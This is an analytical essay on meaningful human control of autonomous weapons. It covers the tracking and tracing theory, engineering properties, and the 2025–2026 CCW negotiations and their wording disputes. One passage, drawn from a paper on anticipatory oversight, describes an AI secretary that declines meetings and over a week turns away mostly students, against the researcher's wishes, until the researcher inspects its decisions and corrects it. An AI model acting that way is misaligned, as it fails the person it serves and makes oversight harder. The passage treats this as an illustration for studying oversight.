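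John Fischer and Mark Ravizza published that theory, "guidance control", in 1998 to explain how people can be responsible for what they do even if earlier causes fully determine it. The theory sets two conditions. The process that leads to the action must respond to reasons, so that the person would act differently in enough situations where there was a strong reason to. The process must also be the person's own. Someone with severe agoraphobia who sees every reason to go into the street and help an injured neighbour, but cannot do it, fails the first condition. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons but fails the second, because the reasons are somebody else's. A person who knowingly settles an important question by tossing a coin has made the coin part of their own way of deciding, and cannot blame it for the result.

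Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous weapon as part of the process by which people act, much like the coin. They turn Fischer and Ravizza's two conditions into requirements for the whole arrangement of people, software and procedures.

The first requirement is *tracking*. The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. They borrow the term from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which asks what someone would have believed if the facts had been different. Applied to children near a target, tracking means:

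- if children were there, the system would detect them;
- if no children were there, it would not report any;
- if the people responsible had a morally different reason, the system would behave differently.

A correct result is therefore not enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a program that correctly told wolves from huskies in photographs, but did so by the snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A munition that recognised air-defence vehicles by the gravel around them, as Shaya's radar networks partly did, would also be tracking the wrong thing, even if it had not yet hit a bus by mistake.

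The second requirement, *tracing*, is that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and also that others may justly hold them responsible for those effects. The idea comes from cases such as drunk driving. A driver may be too drunk to control the car at the moment of the crash, but responsibility traces back to the earlier decision to drink. Similarly, a commander who cannot stop the dive may be responsible for having launched the munition without learning its limits.

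### People at the controls and systems left alone

By this standard, a person may operate a weapon without having control of it. When a Patriot battery shot down an F/A-18 in 2003, the officer had ordered the launchers to ready only as preparation. The battery's action did not track that reason, and the officer did not understand what the order would do.

Conversely, an unattended weapon may be under control. A munition without a radio link could be under control if it was used over a stretch of desert that a well-informed commander had confirmed was empty, and if it attacked only what the commander had good reason to attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with the legal scholar Mark Roorda that control does not always require a person to decide immediately before each attack. But they doubt his view that NATO's existing targeting procedures are enough. Citing the former war-crimes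 prosecutor Dan Saxon, they list what a general would have to assess, including the weapon's ability to comply with the law in that particular place, the risk of hacking, the staff's ability to switch it off at once, and the operators' training. Making the general responsible for the weapon does not ensure that the general has time to learn all this.

Control can be missing even when everyone means well. Suppose the programmers know that the munition confuses buses with air-defence vehicles, but assume that commanders will deal with it. The commanders accept that they are responsible, but think the munition never makes this error. Tracing requires someone who both knows about the error and accepts responsibility, and nobody here does both.

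A war criminal, on the other hand, can have full control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven consider a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the law of war but uses it in an unlawful attack to gain a military advantage. The weapon does what the commander wants, and the commander is clearly guilty. Meaningful human control in this sense makes people responsible for what a weapon does without ensuring that they act rightly.

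### Four properties engineers can build

Tracking and tracing are too abstract to give an engineer as specifications. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) derived a more practical set of four properties from them, using automated cars and AI-based hiring as examples. They regard the four properties as necessary but not sufficient for meaningful human control.

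The first is an explicit moral operating domain. Carmakers already define the roads and weather in which an automated car can drive safely. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues would also define where it *ought* to operate. The munition might work well technically over a village on a clear day, yet its moral domain could exclude villages. Engineers can enforce some limits by geofencing, which keeps a machine inside set coordinates. Geofencing can't enforce a limit such as "no excessive harm", so people still have to judge unclear cases.

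People and machines also need compatible representations of the task, the surroundings and each other's abilities. When a commander says "air-defence vehicle", they mean a vehicle with a particular military role, but the software may represent only a long body with something raised on top. It could therefore mistake a bus with luggage on its roof for an air-defence vehicle. Commanders should be taught about this difference, and the screen should show how the software has classified an object and what it tends to confuse such objects with.

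The third property matches responsibility to ability and authority. In a rule adapted from the engineer Frank Flemisch and colleagues, nobody should have more authority than ability, or more responsibility than authority:

ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

An operator may have formal authority to stop every dive but be unable to do so once the enemy jams the link. The army should not then hold the operator responsible for failing to stop the munition. Responsibility would lie with whoever chose to launch it where jamming was likely.

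Finally, there must be explicit links between what the machine does and what people decided. People who make morally important decisions must know beforehand that they are responsible for them, and investigators must be able to identify afterwards which decisions led to the outcome. Identifying those decisions is difficult when a munition's records are destroyed as it explodes. The munition could transmit its records during flight, but jamming would block the transmission, so the army should at least keep a record of the software version, the target profile, the search area and the name of the person who approved each.

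### Whose reasons count

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only that the reasons be human and relevant. The reasons could belong to the commander, the designers, lawmakers or somebody else, and these people may disagree. An air force commander may want a radar destroyed at once, while a local commander wants the road there left safe for refugees. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes tracking in terms of the people a system *affects*. For a weapon, those people would include the enemy soldiers it attacks, who would want the attack to fail.

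Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, identified an ambiguity in the word "reasons" when control is defined as responsiveness to human reasons, because a person's motive may differ from what they have good reason to do. If a commander wants revenge on a village, a weapon that tracks the motive will attack it, while one that tracks good reasons will not. Veluwenkamp argues that good reasons are the ones that matter. But the presence of children nearby is a reason for everyone not to attack, so a weapon's response to it does not show whose control the weapon is under.

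Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, answer that the reasons an AI system should track come from people's roles. A university researcher's role carries duties to students and colleagues, and an AI system acting for the researcher should track them. This answer suits the military well, because the law of war gives specific duties to those who plan or decide on attacks. It identifies the commander as someone whose reasons count, but it does not settle conflicts between two commanders, or between an order and the law. An army would need to resolve these conflicts before launch, and the law would limit what either commander could ask of the weapon.

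### How to measure tracking

Tracking concerns what would have happened in other circumstances, which nobody can observe directly. Testers can approximate it by changing one morally important fact at a time. For example, they could stage the same scene with and without children near an air-defence vehicle and calculate:

T = P(attack | no children) − P(attack | children)

If the unit attacks in 95% of the scenes without children and 10% of those with them, T is 0.85. A unit that ignored children would score about zero, as would one that never attacked. The test should include the whole unit, because a commander who keeps the munition away from schools can make the unit respond to children even if the munition's camera cannot detect them. A high score would not by itself make the weapon acceptable, since this unit still attacks in 10% of the scenes with children. Testers would need a separate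 limit on that rate, and where to set it is a moral question.

The test also covers only the reasons testers think of. Baum and colleagues use Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's distinction between reasons close to an action and more distant ones, such as plans and values. A self-driving car may brake and merge perfectly without responding to its passenger's wish to get home safely rather than quickly. Similarly, the munition may correctly identify a radar that is no longer worth attacking because the air raid has been cancelled. To detect this failure, testers would have to vary the mission's purpose as well as the objects in view.

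Most measurement of meaningful human control so far involves cars. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a study that interviewed 103 users of Tesla's driver-assistance features to examine tracking and tracing. Interviews can show whether users understand a machine and think it does what they want. They would be less useful for weapons, because operators may never learn that a weapon hit the wrong target, and the people it hit may be dead. The behavioural measurements in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, which also starts from tracking and tracing, would suit weapons better.

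### Whether tracing creates scapegoats

Since the tracing condition requires only one suitable person, an army could formally satisfy it by naming a junior officer. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues warn against using people as ethical or legal scapegoats. Bo cites studies of aviation accidents in which responsibility stayed with the pilot even though automated systems had taken over much of the flying.

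A similar thing happened after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. US investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at a phone, but also that the company had a poor safety culture and its software was not designed to expect people crossing outside a crosswalk. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, although people with much more control over the software were also at fault.

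Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can reply that a nominated scapegoat would not meet their condition, because the person must actually understand the system. This is a good reply, but the person also needs the power to act on that understanding. An engineer might fully understand that the munition confuses buses with radars, and accept some responsibility, but have no authority to stop the army from using it. The rule that responsibility must match ability and authority addresses this problem. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* likewise argues, about companies, that assigning responsibility to people without control "preserves the gap by design".

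Baum and colleagues avoid scapegoats in another way, by separating answering for a harm from deserving blame for it. On their view, whoever delegates a task to an AI agent must explain and justify the arrangement if it causes harm, even if they were not at fault, because they had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. In the bus example, the commander would have to tell the parents why the search area included a school route and what tests supported the launch. This could happen without a trial. Some parents would reasonably find the explanation inadequate, and it would be inadequate if the commander had been reckless.

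### Whether the account permits too much autonomy

Critics such as Asaro want a person to make a decision close in time to each attack. Tracking and tracing do not require this, so an army could claim that a weapon searching for days still follows its designers' reasons. But in 2018 Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven judged that weapons attacking without supervision in unstructured surroundings would not be under meaningful human control, because they could not respond to distinctions such as whether a civilian has joined the fighting. This objection would weaken as the technology improved. Asaro's would not, because he thinks a person must decide about each life, however well the weapon tracks human reasons.

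The newest work extends the idea to AI systems that act for long periods without supervision. Baum and colleagues, who write about AI agents in general rather than weapons, argue that checking each action would defeat the purpose of such agents. They propose that people specify beforehand an agent's purposes, what it may not do, which considerations matter and when it must ask for help, then inspect what it did and revise the instructions. Their example is an AI secretary that declines meetings for a researcher. Each refusal looks sensible, but over a week the secretary turns away mostly students, which the researcher would never have wanted. The researcher discovers the pattern by inspecting the secretary's decisions and corrects it.

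This resembles what a careful commander would do with target profiles, search areas and rules for aborting an attack. But the researcher can apologise to the students and reschedule, whereas a commander who learns through inspection that the munition attacks school buses learns it too late to prevent the harm. An army would therefore have to do most of this learning in exercises with empty buses. Baum and colleagues hold that people should defer using a system that cannot meet their conditions. For a munition that searches populated areas without a radio link, that could mean waiting until tests show that it reliably avoids attacking buses.

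## Human judgement or human control: what states have agreed

A commander who inspects a field, launches a loitering munition over it and then loses the radio link has exercised judgement but can no longer control the munition. Diplomats choosing between "human judgement" and "human control" are mostly arguing about cases like this. A person can finish judging before launch, while control suggests being able to steer or stop the weapon for as long as it is active. The ICRC's position, that people must control a weapon's effects, falls between the two, because a commander can control the effects by choosing an empty field.

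During the UN talks of September 2026 the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, changed "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment". The control need not be human under the new wording, because "human" no longer describes both nouns. According to the United Nations transcript, Israel welcomed the change because people could easily read the older phrase to mean ongoing human control over the weapon. Portugal insisted that control must be inherently human. The United Kingdom replied that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls an army may need, and that the critical thing is human judgement in applying the law. On the British view, a geofence that keeps a munition out of a village is a form of control even though nobody is operating it.

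### The American directive

The United States has favoured "judgment" since 2012, when the Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09. The department revised the directive in January 2023 but kept its central rule that designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the United States explained that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible, because the right level differs between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. It added that human judgement requires a person to decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but not to control it manually or pick each target.

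The directive supports this loose standard with detailed procedures. Its text, which CNAS (2023) published with comments, covers weapons from design and testing to use in combat, and applies to guided munitions "capable of automated target selection". Under the testing standard described in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, a system must complete its engagements within the time its commander and operator intended, or break off or ask an operator for further input. It must also be robust enough to minimise unintended engagements and the risk that somebody else takes control of it. If machine learning changes how the system operates, it must go through testing again.

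Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice, once before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, with the head of research joining the first and the head of acquisition the second. Some weapons are exempt from these reviews, including supervised systems that defend bases and ships against fast or massed attacks. If there is an urgent military need, the deputy secretary can waive the senior reviews but not the legal review. The 2023 revision also created a working group to support the process, which Scharre, commenting for CNAS, described as putting "the bureaucratic machinery in place".

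The loitering munition would need both approvals, because it hunts vehicles and does not defend a base. The officials could approve it to search 100 square kilometres for two hours, since the directive sets no maximum area, search time or error rate. The directive's testing rules are stricter than anything states have agreed internationally. But the department that wants the weapon also decides what level of judgement is appropriate, and a later secretary of defense can rewrite the directive without asking Congress.

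### From principles to a draft

CCW states agreed in 2013 to hold informal expert meetings on LAWS, as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* recounts. In 2019 states endorsed 11 guiding principles, which avoided both sides' preferred terms. Under these principles, humanitarian law applies in full, people remain responsible, and "human-machine interaction" must ensure lawful use. That phrase could describe anything from choosing every target to writing the software. In 2023 the Group of Experts concluded more specifically that states should limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of a weapon's operation.

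Later that year, states told the Group to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The last phrase let Russia and the United States take part without accepting that the result would be a treaty. In den Bosch then developed a "rolling text", which he revised after each round of talks.

The December 18, 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) combined two prohibitions specific to these weapons with a longer list of recommendations. It prohibited states from using LAWS that were inherently indiscriminate or otherwise incapable of lawful use, and LAWS whose effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires in the circumstances. The second prohibition could rule out a weapon that the first allowed, because of where a state wanted to use it.

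The draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and recommended these measures to provide it:

- a responsible chain of command, in which a person assesses the legal obligations;
- effects that users can adequately anticipate and control, with limits on types of target, duration, area and number of engagements;
- no significant change to the mission's parameters without human intervention, including through learning during the mission;
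- timely deactivation, or a mechanism by which the weapon destroys or disables itself;
- a defined perimeter, and use against military objects only.

The draft said that states "should" take these measures, whereas the bans used the word "prohibited". It also gave no figures, so a commander could have followed the second recommendation by setting limits of 100 square kilometres, two hours and one engagement, provided the effects were foreseeable within them. A timer that destroyed the munition after two hours would have satisfied the fourth recommendation, even if nobody could stop the munition before then. Despite its wording, the draft therefore allowed for a well-prepared commander having no control over the munition after launch.

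It also lacked any requirement that weapons be predictable or reliable. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that participants noticed this at an online consultation in January. By July the chair had added one. According to the ICRC, the July draft required the functions that identify, select and engage targets to be adequately predictable and reliable, and also dealt with traceability and explainability.

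### The September report

The Group's last session opened on August 31, 2026, with five days to agree on a final text. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to adopt the July draft or something stronger. Most delegations wanted to keep the draft's structure, but because the Group works by consensus, the few that did not could insist on changes.

States disagreed about the requirement of predictability from the start. According to the United Nations transcript, Ukraine thought it reflected "ordinary common sense", since any responsible commander wants a predictable weapon. Australia and Singapore wanted to add "adequately" or "sufficiently" before it, and the United Arab Emirates questioned what standard it set. The United Kingdom warned that some delegates misunderstood "traceable", which engineers use to mean that the data and logic behind a system's output can be reconstructed, not that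 a weapon can be traced to a responsible person. Liivoja had raised similar doubts about how states would define such terms.

On September 3 the chair circulated a revised draft. It still required predictability, reliability and traceability, though Chile noted that explainability no longer had the same status. The chair had also removed paragraph 34 of the earlier draft, which would have barred states from manufacturing or transferring LAWS that could not be used lawfully. Norway called the draft a "razor-thin landing zone" and warned that it would struggle to support a weaker text, according to the United Nations transcript.

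The text became weaker the next day. That evening the chair "stopped the clock", a diplomatic device for finishing after a deadline, and delegates adopted the report, officially dated September 4, in the early hours of September 5. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) attributes the late changes to "certain states, including Russia and the United States". Austria, which joined the consensus, complained a week later that a few delegations had introduced changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental, and that important paragraphs had disappeared.

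The table compares the adopted text with the December draft.

| Subject | December 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons covered | A "functionally integrated combination" that "can identify, select, and engage a target" | A combination "operating together" that "is capable of" doing so "in a way that results in loss of life" |
| Effects | No use if people cannot anticipate and limit the effects | Probably kept, as paragraph 32 |
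| Human role | "Human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
| Applicable law | International law, "in particular IHL" | The law applicable in armed conflict |
| Ethics | "Due regard for ethical considerations" | Deleted |
| Predictability and reliability | Not mentioned | Not mentioned, after appearing in the July draft |
| Manufacture and transfer | States "shall refrain" if nobody could use the weapon lawfully | Deleted |
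| Design and development | States must take the rules into account | Deleted |
| Legal review | States "should" review new weapons and significant modifications | States "must" conduct reviews |

Dropping the predictability requirement looks worse when compared with the July draft than with the December draft, which never had one. The ban in paragraph 32 partly overlaps with the deleted requirement, since nobody can anticipate the effects of a wildly unpredictable weapon. But the ban applies when somebody uses a weapon, whereas the requirement would have applied years earlier, to the engineers who built it and the officials who bought it. The chair told delegates in September that the remaining measures still depend on people being able to understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances.

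The deletion of the old paragraph 34 was a clearer loss. Without it, the text does not discourage a state from making or selling a weapon that would be unlawful wherever anyone used it. Some states had practical objections to the paragraph. Australia said that a future instrument would need exceptions for countermeasures, because an army may want a few copies of an enemy's weapon to learn how to defeat it. The December draft had already allowed this. Ukraine asked whether the paragraph was meant to resemble the absolute bans in treaties on weapons of mass destruction. New Zealand thought the Group could have kept the substance in less prescriptive wording.

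Human Rights Watch also objects that the text now refers only to humanitarian law. The chair's summary used a slightly broader phrase, "international law applicable in armed conflict". During the talks, Panama had argued that humanitarian law is not the only branch of law that applies in war, so governments may still disagree about whether human rights law is included. Either way, the narrower reference offers little protection to people facing autonomous weapons used by police or border guards in peacetime.

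### Which weapons the text covers

Paragraph 25 of the report characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair put on record before the report's adoption that the Group understood the words "is capable of" to apply to the whole description, so a system's original purpose and main function are irrelevant. A drone that can select and attack people by itself would count even if its maker sold it for manual use. This avoids a problem with the Kargu-2, which looks the same from outside whether or not a person is flying it.

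Under the paragraph, a weapon also still counts as a LAWS if people give it only a set of potential targets, or the characteristics of such targets. It does not count as one if they have themselves determined a "specific group of targets", such as a particular enemy formation. The US directive similarly classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if it engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

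If a commander sends the loitering munition to find air-defence vehicles anywhere in 100 square kilometres, the munition is a LAWS, because the commander has specified only a category of target and the software selects which vehicle to attack. If a surveillance drone has already found four such vehicles parked beside a barn, and the commander directs the munition to hit one of them, the four are a specific group and the exclusion applies.

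Suppose, though, that the four vehicles drive off before the munition arrives, and two identical vehicles from another unit are on the same road. The commander chose the original four, but the munition's software cannot tell the two groups apart, so in practice it is now searching for a category. The chair's explanation does not cover this case. The exclusion is therefore convincing only if the weapon can keep track of the chosen group, or if the group cannot move far in the time available.

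The two parts of the paragraph are also in some tension, because the main sentence depends on what a system can do, while the exclusion depends on what people did before a particular attack. The same munition with the same software could be a LAWS in one attack and not in another. This matters little for a rule about conducting attacks, but it would be awkward for a rule about manufacturing or exporting weapons, because no one at the factory knows how the buyer will choose targets.

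In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari doubts the chair's view that "a combination … operating together" is equivalent to the older phrase about functional integration. For example, a military weather station may send data to a missile battery that can fire without it. The station was not part of the weapon under the older wording, but it might be under the newer one. Modern armies also link many sensors and computers, whose roles in finding and checking targets can change from hour to hour. A state's legal review might then have to include equipment that nobody thinks of as a weapon. Sari does not think this breadth is necessarily a flaw, but considers it unclear whether states intended it.

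An attack that falls outside paragraph 25 can still be unlawful. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* argues that the duty to verify a target applies to the particular object, not to its category. Knowing that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives does not establish that a sensor has detected a launcher "rather than an ice-cream van". The commander targeting four vehicles beside a barn has a specific group of targets, but still has to check that they are air-defence vehicles.

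### How governments read the result

Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that nearly 130 countries had agreed on the text. However, some of them interpreted its wording very differently.

Before the text was adopted, Turkey stated for the record that it understood every "must" as referring to duties each state already had. On that reading, the change from "should" to "must" in the clause on legal reviews may add nothing for Turkey and other states outside Protocol I, although it looks like one of the text's few gains since December. Turkey also said that the text does not require constant direct human control, and that weapons may act autonomously within mission parameters that a person has authorised. It joined the consensus but opposed any legally binding instrument.

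Governments also disagreed about whether the measures of control were obligatory. Canada said the measures were not existing obligations and did not all have to be applied together, so a state could choose those that suited the circumstances. The ICRC thought every autonomous weapon needed all of them, though the details would vary. It pointed out that the measures were already very general, with no maximum area or period. Bangladesh feared that wording such as "can limit" would turn essential safeguards into options. Under Canada's reading, the commander of the munition could omit a time limit if the area was small enough, whereas the ICRC's would require limits on both time and area.

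Russia explained in the week after the session that it considers existing law fully sufficient. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcript records its view that human control is important but that each state should decide its form. Russia also sees "big advantages" in these weapons for complying with humanitarian law. A state with this position can endorse "control and human judgment" without changing its practices.

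China supports developing rules within the CCW and said it wanted a "mutually acceptable" mandate for the next stage. It had earlier proposed banning a narrow class of weapons. In a 2022 working paper, it described "unacceptable" autonomous weapons as lethal, free of human intervention throughout, impossible to terminate, indiscriminate, and able to evolve by learning. The loitering munition would not meet this description because it has fixed software and can carry a self-destruct timer. It is hard to imagine an army wanting a weapon that met the description.

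The United Kingdom called the report a significant milestone and asked for a mandate that could command broad support. Austria wanted negotiations on a protocol to begin at once, and argued that another round of discussion without that aim would not resolve anything. The ICRC had asked in August for negotiations in 2027. It considered the July draft strong enough as a basis for negotiations but not as a final text, because it mostly restated existing law. It still wanted the two additions described earlier, a ban on targeting people and a rule limiting targets to objects that are military by nature. The ban would prohibit autonomous attacks on people regardless of how much human judgement or control was involved.

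### The Review Conference of November 2026

The Group had recommended that the CCW's Seventh Review Conference consider and endorse its text, and decide by consensus how to continue. The conference met in Geneva from November 16 and ended after four in the morning on Saturday, November 21. According to *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The News International, Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced some formal meetings to be cancelled, and negotiators spent much of the last night on a few words.

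The final document gives the Group of Experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument on LAWS. Jurist reports that states postponed the choice between a binding protocol and a non-binding framework until the Group finishes drafting, when it is to recommend one. The Group's previous task was only to formulate elements of an instrument, so this is progress. But a government that opposes a treaty has conceded nothing, because it can take part in the drafting for two years and then refuse to make the result binding.

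Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, and the Swiss foreign ministry called the outcome a significant step forward. An unnamed diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Reuters it was "disappointing but could have been much worse". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

Support for negotiations had grown quickly. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 by August 2026, including 66 parties to the CCW. Human Rights Watch put the total at 76 by the end of the September session, including 70 parties, or about 55% of the treaty's 128 members. Halfway through the November conference, Stop Killer Robots published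 *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, and Reuters also reported about 100.

The last jump probably overstates how fast opinion changed. Jurist describes the 98 as "supporting or open to" negotiating a binding instrument, which is a looser test than being ready to negotiate a particular text. Campaigners also compiled most of these figures. Even so, a majority of CCW members clearly wanted to negotiate, led at the conference by Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. Under the consensus rule, one member could block negotiations even if the other 127 were in favour, and the United States, Russia and Israel were all against.

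### The case for and against a binding treaty

Supporters of a treaty point first to governments' disagreements over existing law. Austria warned of "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations", and in the September debates governments did disagree on whether the law requires human control and which measures are obligatory. In March 2026 a Reuters report carried by ThePrint included In den Bosch's summary of a related argument, that new rules are needed to close gaps in accountability. Supporters add that states are free to create new rules. At an earlier round of talks, recorded in Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, Austria cited the Convention on Cluster Munitions and said that developing the law in this way is states' job.

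Opponents reply that existing rules already forbid every attack a sensible treaty would forbid. At the November conference, the United States preferred voluntary norms, which governments can agree on and revise more quickly than a treaty. It has supported the Group of Experts as a forum, including in its 2024 submission to the UN, but has not accepted that the group's work should lead to a treaty. Opponents also fear that a treaty would stop armies from using weapons that spare civilians. The United States claims that autonomy has this benefit, according to the Congressional Research Service (2022).

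This hope extends beyond countries that oppose a treaty. In resolution 80/57, the UN General Assembly recognised that new technologies could "help to better protect civilians in conflict in certain circumstances". But the possible benefit is a much better argument against banning all autonomous weapons than against regulating them. If the munition really is more accurate than artillery, its makers should be able to show this in tests, and limits on area and time would not prevent its use where it works well. The benefit counts against a ban on targeting people, because that ban would apply however accurate the weapon became.

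The claim that existing law is enough is weakest where governments disagree about what that law requires. But a treaty would settle those disagreements only if it included an answer, and negotiators reached consensus on the September text partly by leaving out disputed words. If states made that text binding, two of them could still reach opposite conclusions about a two-hour search over villages. Making it binding would strengthen the clear prohibitions and give courts and other governments something to cite. It would help less with "control and human judgment" unless negotiators added limits or agreed on a way to set them.

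A majority of states could get stronger wording by moving the talks out of the CCW, as some observers and former military officials suggest in the Reuters report. Governments did this for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, when consensus talks had stalled. Such a treaty could include the ICRC's ban on targeting people and would bind every state that joined. But the United States and Russia have stayed out of both earlier treaties and would probably stay out of this one. Members may also leave when they feel threatened. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have withdrawn from the mine treaty since December 2025, citing the danger from Russia. Keeping the talks in the CCW means the main producers of autonomous weapons take part, but any of them can block the outcome in 2028.
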